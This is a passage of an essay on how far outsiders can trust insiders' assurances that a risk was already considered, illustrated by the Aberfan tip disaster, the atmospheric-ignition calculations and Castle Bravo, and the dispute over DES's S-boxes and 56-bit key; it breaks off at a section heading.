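# When outsiders spot risks that insiders missed in AI and technology development

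## What it means for insiders to have "already thought of it"

People with no part in building a technology often raise objections that seem obvious. Villagers ask what happens if the waste heap above them moves, and newspaper readers ask whether an experiment could get out of hand. Experts and onlookers often reply that the people in charge must have thought of that. Whether to believe this reply is an old question that has come up over nuclear weapons, encryption, medical machines and particle physics. It now comes up over artificial intelligence, where companies publish their own accounts of how dangerous their systems are and the public sees only part of the evidence.

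The reply that insiders have "already thought of it" assumes that experts don't overlook obvious objections, so they must have dealt with this one. That inference is often sound. Someone who wonders whether a new bridge can withstand high winds can safely assume that the designers calculated the wind load, because design codes require the calculation and a second engineer checks it, so it doesn't depend on anyone happening to think of the question.

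Where no such procedure exists, the inference assumes that four steps all succeed when a danger is real. Someone inside has to notice the danger and tell the people with the power to act, who then have to examine it rather than trust that all is well, and act on what they find. If, for illustration, each step succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier steps have succeeded, all four succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. Roughly one real danger in three then goes unaddressed, even in an organisation that is good at every step. Expertise mainly helps people notice dangers, and does much less to make managers listen.

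The philosopher Sandy Goldberg describes similar reasoning in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*. A friend refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades because he thought he would have heard about it. The same reasoning works well for a sports fan who hears no news of a trade and concludes that the team has not yet traded its star player. Reporters cover such a trade quickly, but they gave the fall in poverty little coverage. Likewise, "If it were dangerous, they would have stopped" is only as reliable as the flow of information about the danger to the people who could stop.

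### Terms

An insider works on the technology, or for the body responsible for it, and can see non-public evidence about it. An outsider is anyone else. Outsiders can be experts, users, members of the public, or reviewers with temporary access from a developer, so an outsider may well know more about the subject than the insiders do.

An objection is a claim that the technology could cause a specific harm, or that an argument for its safety fails at a specific point. General unease does not count, because nobody can check it.

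Real anticipation means that insiders had examined the specific objection before anyone raised it, in a way that could have shown it to be right. The last condition matters most. If someone mentions a risk at a meeting and a senior colleague says it will be fine, they haven't examined it, because nothing they did could have shown that the risk was real. Assumed anticipation means that insiders or onlookers believe somebody dealt with the objection, although nobody examined it in this way.

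A risk counts as handled if insiders showed it to be negligible or reduced it. Insiders can anticipate a risk without handling it, as when a company carefully measures a danger and then accepts it. They can also anticipate a risk and still misjudge it, because an honest test can give misleading results.

### Five states of an objection

Before outsiders raise an objection, it can stand in any of five states inside the organisation.

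1. Never considered. A family books a holiday cottage, and nobody wonders whether the grandmother can manage the stairs.
2. Noticed by someone, but not passed to those who decide. A kitchen porter finds the fridge warm and does not mention it to the chef.
3. Closed by an untested assumption. A landlord tells a tenant that the boiler is safe, since the previous owner must have had it serviced.
4. Investigated and answered. A tenant asks about a crack in the wall, and the landlord produces a surveyor's measurements from last spring, which show that it is not widening.
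5. Investigated, found real, and accepted or concealed. A garage tests the brakes of a used car, finds them worn and sells it anyway, with or without telling the buyer.

Insiders have anticipated a risk only if they have investigated it, whatever they found. They have handled an objection only if they have answered it, either by showing that there is no danger or by explaining how they fixed it. The garage, for example, did anticipate the brake failure. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart from neglect, because a landlord with a surveyor's figures and a landlord with an unserviced boiler can both sincerely say that there is nothing to worry about.

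An organisation can also be in more than one state at a time, because different insiders know different things. Steve Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, discusses the North Sea oil platform of that name, where a fire and explosion killed 167 people in July 1988. Workers had reported gas leaks to a foreman on board, but the operator, Occidental Petroleum, said afterwards that those reports never reached its onshore offices. Tombs argues that managers treated the workforce and its unions as "outside groups" with no legitimate voice on safety. His point that employment does not guarantee a hearing still holds, although by the definitions above, platform workers who could see the operator's non-public evidence were insiders. Their warnings fit the state in which someone notices a risk but the decision-makers never hear about it.

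### Turner's study and the tip at Aberfan

The best-known study of ignored outside warnings is the sociologist Barry Turner's *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). Turner studied the public inquiries into three British disasters: the slide of a coal-waste tip at Aberfan in South Wales in 1966, the collision of a train with a road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973. He looked for what the three had in common in the years beforehand, which he called the incubation period, when events that contradict the official view of the hazard build up without being noticed or understood. The common features he listed included rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the larger one, and neglect of outside complaints. He found that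 organisations dismissed warnings from non-members because they assumed that they knew better, which is the everyday inference made by insiders about themselves.

Before the Aberfan disaster, the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, had been piling colliery waste in tips on the mountainside above the village school. According to Hansard (1967), the record of debates in Parliament, the deputy borough engineer of Merthyr Tydfil wrote a number of letters in 1963 under the heading "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools", and in 1964 a councillor, Mrs Williams, told the town's planning committee that if the tip moved it could threaten the whole school. The Board answered the council's complaints by saying that experts were dealing with the matter; as early as 1950 it had written that it was constantly checking the position of the tips.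 Alderman Tudor, who had raised the matter himself, told the later inquiry why he gave way to the Board's representative: "As a layman I could not argue with him". On 21 October 1966 Tip 7 slid onto the school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, most of them children. The tribunal of inquiry blamed the Coal Board, which had no policy on tipping. According to the political scientist Iain McLean in *Aberfan*, neither of the two area engineers had inspected the tip, although one of them claimed to have done so after the council complained.

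So the assurance the council received was not based on an examination. The 1950 letter could not have covered Tip 7, which the Board didn't start until 1958. According to the Glamorgan Archives, which hold the Board's papers, nobody assembled comprehensive information about all the Board's tips until the tribunal recommended it. Local staff may have looked at individual tips, but the Board lacked complete information about the tips it said it was checking.

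Tip 7 had already moved in late 1963. The Board put this down to a run of tailings, the fine wet waste left over from cleaning coal, which would have come off the surface and left the heap itself sound. It stopped putting tailings there but carried on with ordinary spoil. The landslide researcher Dave Petley (2016), in *Aberfan*, quotes the tribunal on what the Board's own expert witness conceded on the 66th day of hearings: an aerial photograph showed that the body of the tip had slipped, and any proper investigation would inevitably have observed the result. Meanwhile the Board had been filling in the hole left by the slip. The tribunal, in a passage reproduced in Single Aspect's *Aberfan remembered* (2016), called this the course of action most likely to cause another slide. This is a nearly pure case of an objection being closed by an untested assumption. The tailings also look very much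 like one of Turner's decoys, since the Board dealt with them, as the letters had asked, but not with the slope.

The same history includes another case like the kitchen porter's. In December 1939 a tip slid across a main road at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan, and an engineer at the private company that owned the tip wrote an illustrated memorandum on why colliery tips slide. A copy went to a man who later became the Coal Board's divisional mechanical engineer. The tribunal thought that the disaster would probably not have happened if people had heeded the memorandum. Instead, in its words, someone "put [it] into a drawer", where it lay forgotten until 1965.

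McLean thinks status partly explains why men who had spent their lives around coal missed what a councillor could see. Mining prestige belonged to those who worked underground, and the government's mines inspectors, many of whom had risen through the same ranks, passed the tips daily without noticing the bulges or the water coming out at the foot of Tip 7. One witness told the tribunal that even a lawyer on a country walk who knew nothing about tips could not have missed the stream that Tip 7 later covered. This undermines the first step of the inference, because something obvious to an outsider may not be obvious to insiders. The outsider may notice it because he lacks the training that taught them to look elsewhere.

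Outsiders are not always right. Tombs quotes a safety researcher, Bellamy, who observed in 1984 that complex organisations can mistake informed outsiders for "uninformed alarmists". But some outsiders are uninformed alarmists, and organisations have to tell the two apart. In a later article, as summarised by the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, Turner advised managers to understand the reasons for outside complaints, which does not require giving in to them.

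### Two distortions in case histories

Aberfan is a powerful example, and for that reason a treacherous one. Two distortions affect it and every other case history of this kind.

People who know an outcome judge it to have been more foreseeable than people who don't, and they pick out of the record the few sentences that pointed to it. In 1964 the councillor's remark about the school was one conditional sentence in a planning committee, though it now reads like prophecy. The engineers' letters of the year before were about slurry, a nuisance the village knew from repeated flooding. Petley quotes the tribunal's observation that the vast majority of witnesses denied realising that a slide could ever reach the village. Some of them had a motive to say so, but probably not all. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers "too harshly in the light of the knowledge that hindsight gives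 us", in a passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work. Tombs fairly replies that it is just as easy to be unwise after the event and insist that the warnings were nothing out of the ordinary.

The best protection against hindsight is to rely on evidence that existed at the time. The witness's account of the country walk should be discounted somewhat because it was given after 144 deaths. The evidence of springs under Tip 7 should not be, because the Ordnance Survey had already printed them on its map. A 1944 slide from a tip on the same mountainside had also carried waste about 500 metres and left a scar that anyone could see. The charge against the Coal Board still holds on this evidence, because people could have seen that the assurance had no basis without foreseeing the disaster.

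The other distortion is selection, which careful reading of documents does not correct. People remember warnings that came true, but if an engineer checks a complaint and finds nothing, the note goes into a file and no historian asks for it. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, observed that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed" and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Turner's method has this limit because he began from three disasters, so every outside complaint he met was about a place where disaster had struck. Tombs sets out Turner's four categories of missed information, which range from what is completely unknown to what has no place in the prevailing way of thinking. All four describe failures, and none covers an objection that somebody looked into and answered, because an inquiry into a disaster has little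 occasion to find one.

Studying only the warnings that came before disasters can make warnings look much more reliable than they are. According to Hansard, David Gibson-Watt, the MP for Hereford, told the Commons that South Wales had thousands of coal tips. If people living under 200 of them had complained and one of those tips had slid, an inquiry into the slide would have found a clear warning and a complacent reply. A reader would conclude that complaints about tips are usually right, even though the other 199 had come to nothing. The true number of complaints is unknown; the tribunal's task was to explain one slide. Even if only one complaint in 200 was right, inspecting the tips would have been worth the trouble, but a villager's complaint would have been weak evidence that a particular tip was about to move.

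For this reason, the seven cases that follow include objections that insiders had already answered as well as objections that proved right. Comparing them can help show how a real examination differs from an assumed one. The share that proved right reflects only the choice of cases. Finding out how often outside objections prove right would require counting across a whole class of them.

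## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere? (1942–1976)

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the air and end life on Earth. One of them raised the question in 1942, three years before any bomb existed, and outsiders took it up only after the war. Insiders saw this danger first, unlike at Aberfan, where the neighbours saw a danger that the engineers missed.

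An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only at enormous temperatures, because their positive charges repel each other. In the summer of 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, to make a much bigger bomb. Teller asked whether the same heat might ignite the nitrogen in the air.

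Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the journalist Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory says the calculation took Bethe an hour. By Bethe's account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

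Bethe was hardly neutral. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". But he still did the calculation, which could have proved him wrong. The group needed this check because its intuitions about fusion were unreliable. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite with an atomic bomb, but later found that it was very difficult.

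After Bethe's calculation, Teller had Konopinski study the problem in detail at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

### The calculation

The surviving account of this work is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", dated 14 August 1946. Its central question is whether a patch of burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. If it did, the burning could spread. The three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain.

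They first looked for the most dangerous reaction. Oxygen and argon are more stable than nitrogen and would yield little energy. Clouds of steam over a heated ocean would add hydrogen to the air, but reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen would release too little energy to matter. That left reactions between two nitrogen nuclei, which can form magnesium and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. They assumed that every reaction released this much, although some would release less.

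Next they needed the rate of reaction. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors took the largest value they thought plausible: any two nuclei that touched would react. This gives each nucleus a target area, or cross-section, of about 2 barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The energy gained per nucleus each second is then

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, ⟨σv⟩ is the average of cross-section times relative speed, and Q is the 17.7 MeV. The half avoids counting each pair twice. Physicists often state very high temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV is nearly 12 billion degrees. At that temperature the formula gives about 0.42 MeV per nucleus every microsecond, and the rate rises with the square root of the temperature. In a second version the authors allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes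 reactions much rarer at lower temperatures.

The heated air also loses energy. At these temperatures, air is a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The paper calculates the rate of loss by finding the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

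The report defines the safety factor as the losses divided by the gains. If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, and just beyond 10 MeV it was only about 1.6, which the report called disquieting.

No bomb could have heated the air to anywhere near that temperature, however. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees, because the heat has to spread through the bomb's casing and other inert parts. Ten MeV corresponds to a temperature about a hundred thousand times higher. The hot region would also have to be large, since alpha particles would otherwise escape before giving up their energy. The report put the necessary radius at 57 metres. A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of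 more than a million kilograms of uranium. The report put the share of a bomb's energy available for this at 1 per cent at most, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms. The first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 under the code name Trinity, fissioned about one kilogram of material.

The report gave another reason for confidence. In a large enough ball of hot air, radiation would hit electrons on its way out and take extra energy from them. The air would lose more energy this way as the ball grew, which would stop the reaction after it had spread only a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

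The report still listed several reservations. A deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. "Some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. Even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The summary at the front calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last paragraph says only that it is "unreasonable to expect" one. It also calls further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

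### What they knew before the test

The report came out 13 months after the Trinity test, which complicates the claim that physicists settled the question beforehand. Some popular accounts mistakenly date the report before the test. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, puts it six months before.

Other sources also give evidence of earlier work. The laboratory's official technical history, which David Hawkins completed in 1947, records that the possibility received "the most careful attention" early in the project. By its account, the reaction would have fallen short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60 even at 3 MeV, far above the temperature of any bomb. Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which follows an account by Teller, places Konopinski's proof between the founding of Los Alamos and the bombing of Hiroshima. Later writers also refer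 to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but it has not been found.

Other evidence suggests that the assurance was less complete at the time than Bethe later remembered. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He may have overstated this, since he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe by comparison. A laboratory history, *The Berkeley summer study*, says that the worry did not entirely go away until Trinity, although Bethe had shown that ignition couldn't happen. On the day of the test Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought it had, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

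This counts as anticipation in the previous section's sense, because at least one physicist, and probably several, had examined the specific danger in a way that could have revealed it. But we don't know whether the Trinity team had every argument in the 1946 report. The thin margin at 10 MeV, the effect of escaping radiation and the stated reservations may all date from before the test, or some of them may have been developed in the following year.

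### Outsiders ask the same question

In early 1946, as the US Navy prepared to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, scientists outside the weapons programme began to ask whether a bomb could ignite the sea. One was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who specialised in the physics of high pressures. He admitted in a letter to Bethe that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that "to an outsider" the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak. He also feared a backlash if the public later learned that the tests had gone ahead on flimsy evidence. The August report may have been a response to his letter, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

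Bethe answered the general worry that March in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that physicists from the bomb project had founded. He called the concern "very well taken" and offered a comparison that required no secret data. The centres of ordinary stars are about 20 million degrees, far hotter than the air around a bomb, and they contain the same elements as air and water. Even there, the fastest of the usual reactions would take several million years to use up the sun's carbon. A star keeps its heat because its radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small volume of hot water would cool almost at once. Bethe admitted that the comparison was only supplementary, since the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical. He also wrote that a fresh, detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

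By 1946 outsiders had a public answer, but the full calculation stayed secret until February 1973. Two years later Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the objection in the *Bulletin* in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", warning that a bomb might set off the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. He cited a published figure of three chances in a million. Bethe replied in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley accepted some of the criticisms but proposed other ways a runaway reaction might start, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in seawater. The magazine's editor ended the correspondence by noting that this reaction needs conditions like those inside the sun. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts the exchange.

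Dudley was wrong, and insiders had answered his main objection some thirty years earlier, but his article prompted a useful response. He had asked for new calculations on modern computers, and the government asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the country's second weapons laboratory, to respond to his article. Its director did so within weeks of the article's publication. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) drew on evidence that the 1946 report had lacked. By then, experimenters had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse near the energy at which they overcome their repulsion, and at lower energies the rate fell off much as theory predicted.

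Livermore also simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air. The laboratory assumed a cross-section for nitrogen five times the geometric one and used values 10 to 1,000 times those measured for other reactions. The burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. In a simulated ocean with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, burning added 0.006 per cent, and it did not spread even through pure heavy water. Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller analysis in 1979. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

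### "Three in a million"

Dudley took his figure from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton, and she wrote that he had resolved to stop the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. According to her, calculation then showed that it was slightly less. Other writers have misquoted the figure. An addendum to Horgan's interview, for example, gives the odds as one in three million.

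No known calculation produced the number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no estimate of probability and no basis for deriving one. The report compares energy gained with energy lost, and a safety factor of 1.6 or 60 can't be converted into a probability.

It is harder to tell whether Compton said it. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations closely repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, which casts some doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he had every reason to correct such a damaging claim and is not known to have done so. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Teller used a similar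 figure just as loosely, telling Web of Stories that later work had raised "our assurance of one in a million" to one in many trillions.

The figure is therefore worthless as a measure of the danger. It may be decent evidence of how much danger Compton was willing to accept, or at least of how much he thought in 1959 that he had been willing to accept.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini under the code name Castle Bravo. A caption in the *Bulletin*'s 2025 reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) gives the expected yield as six megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

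The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when a neutron strikes it. Tritium is the heaviest form of hydrogen and fuses readily with deuterium. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can also break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, releasing a neutron that can cause further reactions. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than its designers thought, and the extra fusion caused more fission in its uranium.

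Fallout spread east over inhabited atolls, exposing more than 200 Marshall Islanders on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik, as well as 28 American servicemen at a weather station. The Navy took two days or more to evacuate the islanders. Many suffered burns and hair loss, and many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and all 23 of its crew fell ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The mistake about lithium contributed to the exposure, as did the commanders' decision to go ahead with the test although forecasts showed the winds turning in a less favourable direction.

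Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who later directed the laboratory, told the historian Richard Rhodes that a group there had measured lithium's reactions, but with a technique that missed the relevant one in lithium-7. People often say instead that nobody tested the assumption about lithium-7. Either way, nobody had examined it in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. Outsiders could not have objected either, because the composition of the fuel was secret.

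The same community got the atmosphere right and the lithium wrong partly because the physicists asked different kinds of question. For the atmosphere, they calculated the worst that nitrogen could do, so a reaction they had overlooked would probably still have fallen within their exaggerated assumptions. For Bravo, they estimated the most likely yield, so overlooking a reaction made their estimate too low. A worst-case estimate would have treated all the lithium as if it were lithium-6. Dividing the predicted 6 megatons by lithium-6's share of the lithium, 0.4, gives 15 megatons, which was the actual yield. The exact match is luck, because yields don't scale so neatly, but even a rough estimate of this kind would have given the planners reason to prepare for a much bigger explosion.

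Everyone at Berkeley could see that burning the atmosphere would be a catastrophe, and Teller assigned a capable physicist to the problem. Lithium-7, by contrast, looked like inert filler, so nobody had much reason to treat it as a source of danger.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He observes that the physicists got one of two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He argues that such a record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't infer that the atmosphere had an even chance of burning.

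A score of one out of two means very little, because weapons designers made many calculations and these two stand out only because one concerned the end of the world and the other went badly wrong. A third could be the mistaken belief that deuterium would ignite easily, which erred in the opposite direction. The margins also differed enormously. Bravo's designers were off by a factor of 2.5. An error that size would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but no bomb could have heated the air to anything like that temperature.

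Ord has a stronger case about how far the physicists could trust themselves. Bethe was correct that igniting the nitrogen was "simply impossible", but his statement leaves out the chance that the safety argument itself was flawed, which the physicists of 1945 could not rule out by repeating it. Bravo showed that capable people in the same laboratory could miss an important reaction in a material they had chosen themselves. Nitrogen's reaction rate was also not measured until the 1970s, though "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" had called for better experiments in 1946.

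## The Data Encryption Standard and its secret design (1975–1998)

In 1946 Bethe could reassure the public by pointing to the stars, without revealing anything secret. Thirty years later, outsiders raised two objections to the Data Encryption Standard. Its designers had a good answer to one, but kept it to themselves because it would have revealed a powerful way of breaking codes. The other objection was largely right, and anyone could check it with simple arithmetic.

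A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the traffic between cash machines and a central computer. A thief who tapped the line could otherwise record the message telling a machine to pay out and resend it repeatedly. Coppersmith (1994), who had worked on the IBM team, gives this example in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

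The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for government computers, wanted a single cipher for all unclassified federal data. It asked for proposals in 1973 and 1974, and judged IBM's the best. NBS relied on the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate the design because NSA had almost all the government's expertise in codes. But NSA was responsible for both protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, and the second job gave it a reason to dislike strong ciphers that anyone could buy. NBS published IBM's design in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

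### How DES works

A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros. The cipher splits a message into 64-bit blocks and scrambles each in sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the block with 48 bits of the key using exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result then passes through eight S-boxes (substitution boxes), fixed tables that each turn six bits into four. DES shuffles the output, combines it with the other half of the block and swaps the halves. Someone with the same key can decrypt the message by running the rounds backwards.

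The security of DES depends on its S-boxes, which are lookup tables. Every other step is linear, meaning each output bit is a sum of input bits, so without the S-boxes an attacker could find the key by solving easy equations. NBS published all 512 table entries, but nobody outside IBM and NSA knew why IBM had chosen them.

### The unexplained tables

In September 1976 NBS invited 42 people to a workshop on the mathematics of the cipher. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records much of the argument. Neil Sloane, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, agreed. He said IBM had picked S-boxes that made the cipher stronger, then chosen from those the ones simplest to build on a chip. He could not explain what made them strong, because IBM had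 "inadvertently utilized classified design principles" and NSA had asked it not to disclose them.

This did not satisfy John Scantlin, whose company, Lexar, was considering DES to protect large transfers of money. He said his staff knew how the cipher worked but not why, and that the more they studied it, the more uneasy they grew. They feared a trap door, a hidden regularity that would let anyone who knew about it read messages without the key.

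The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, called the idea of a trap door foolish, and an NBS official told the critics that if something was wrong with the S-boxes, they should say what it was. Tuchman said that IBM had spent 17 man-years analysing the cipher without finding a shortcut. When Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, asked whether the attacks IBM had tried were also classified, Tuchman said they were.

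To a sceptic, this must have sounded much like the Coal Board telling Merthyr Tydfil that experts were dealing with the coal tips. Sloane recommended replacing the tables with random ones. His colleague Robert Morris disagreed because he thought well-designed tables must be much better, but he too was shocked that IBM would not discuss the design.

### The attack IBM already knew

The explanation emerged after two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, began publishing papers in 1990 on a technique called differential cryptanalysis.

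Someone who has both a message and its encrypted form still can't easily trace one to the other, because DES mixes in unknown key bits before every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following two messages at once. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the corresponding parts of the two messages, and that DES combines each with the same key bits, *k*. The difference between the results is

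(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to the S-box without knowing the key. The difference between the outputs is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. In one S-box, for example, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and eight of those pairs give outputs that differ by 0010. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two pairs for each.

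The attacker combines such guesses to predict how a difference will travel through the rounds. He then has the target machine encrypt a huge number of message pairs with a suitable starting difference. Eventually the encrypted forms of one pair differ as he predicted. That pair probably followed the predicted path, which lets him work out some bits of the key.

Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. Of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. Changing one input bit also had to change at least two output bits, so that differences would spread to more S-boxes in later rounds and the attacker would have more guesses to get right.

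His figures also show how much this achieved. The attacker's best path goes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every other round. In each of those rounds, a pair of messages behaves as the attacker predicts about once in 234 tries. It has to do so in six rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. Biham and Shamir's attack needs about that many messages, which the attacker must choose and get the machine that holds the key to encrypt. They would fill more than a thousand terabytes, so the attack was useless in practice.

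The structure that alarmed the critics was therefore meant to protect the cipher, and random tables would have weakened it. An S-box has 192 pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit. In a table filled at random, each pair would have a 5 in 16 chance of breaking the rule that at least two output bits must change, so the table would almost certainly break it many times.

IBM kept the reasons for the design secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

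NSA's comments from June 1977 on Lexar's analysis of the tables support Coppersmith's account. Branstad and colleagues printed them as an appendix. The support matters because Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes, admitted to strong opinions about them, and was writing after the attack had become public, when anyone could have claimed to have known about it all along. Lexar had noticed that changing one input bit always changed at least two output bits. NSA's comment was "S-box design criterion". It made the same comment about a similar rule for changing the two middle bits. Both rules are on the list that Coppersmith explained 17 years later. NSA did not explain the rules' purpose, but they were clearly deliberate.

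However, IBM had not foreseen linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that needed less data, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. Coppersmith wrote that one of IBM's rules had helped against it. He added that a stronger version of the rule would have helped more but, as far as he could remember, had not been among the criteria. Even so, Matsui's attack was harder to carry out than trying every key.

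### The short key

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Whitfield Diffie, who worked with Hellman at Stanford, thought this was too few when he saw the design in 1975. Diffie (1998) writes in *Foreword to Cracking DES* that he first estimated that a machine costing $650 million could find a key in a week. He and Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day.

They presented their design at an earlier NBS workshop, in August 1976, and published it in June 1977. It used a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. Together the chips would test 10¹² keys per second, so trying them all would take

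7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

On average the machine would find the key in half that time. The cost would be about $5,000 per key, spread over the machine's life.

Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key and about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

The official replies were mostly about cost and timing. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) says NBS's own equipment would take 17,000 years. That figure did not address Diffie and Hellman's proposal, because it was for a single unit and they had proposed a million faster ones. The workshop's engineers took the proposal more seriously. They estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million, could not be ready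 before 1990, and had only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Tuchman said a month later that the machine would cost about ten times Hellman's figure and that he did not believe anyone would try.

Some of the insiders' own figures were less reassuring. The same engineers outlined a slower machine that would cost $13.5 million, be ready by 1982 and try every key in three months. They rated its chances at 60 per cent. When Hellman pointed out in September that IBM's estimates were much lower than the official ones, Alan Konheim of IBM replied that IBM had left out development costs.

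There were respectable reasons to keep the key short. Chip makers warned that a longer key could delay their products by two years, and users who needed more security could encrypt their data twice with different keys. The September workshop concluded that 56 bits was adequate for business, 64 would have been better, and 48 would have been unacceptable.

The two sides also disagreed about the threat model, meaning the ways harm could occur that a safety analysis sets out to cover. NBS was thinking of thieves, who would not spend millions of dollars unless they could steal more. Morris agreed that DES was secure against people with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims. Diffie said he worried that an organisation such as NSA could afford the machine.

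### How they settled on 56 bits

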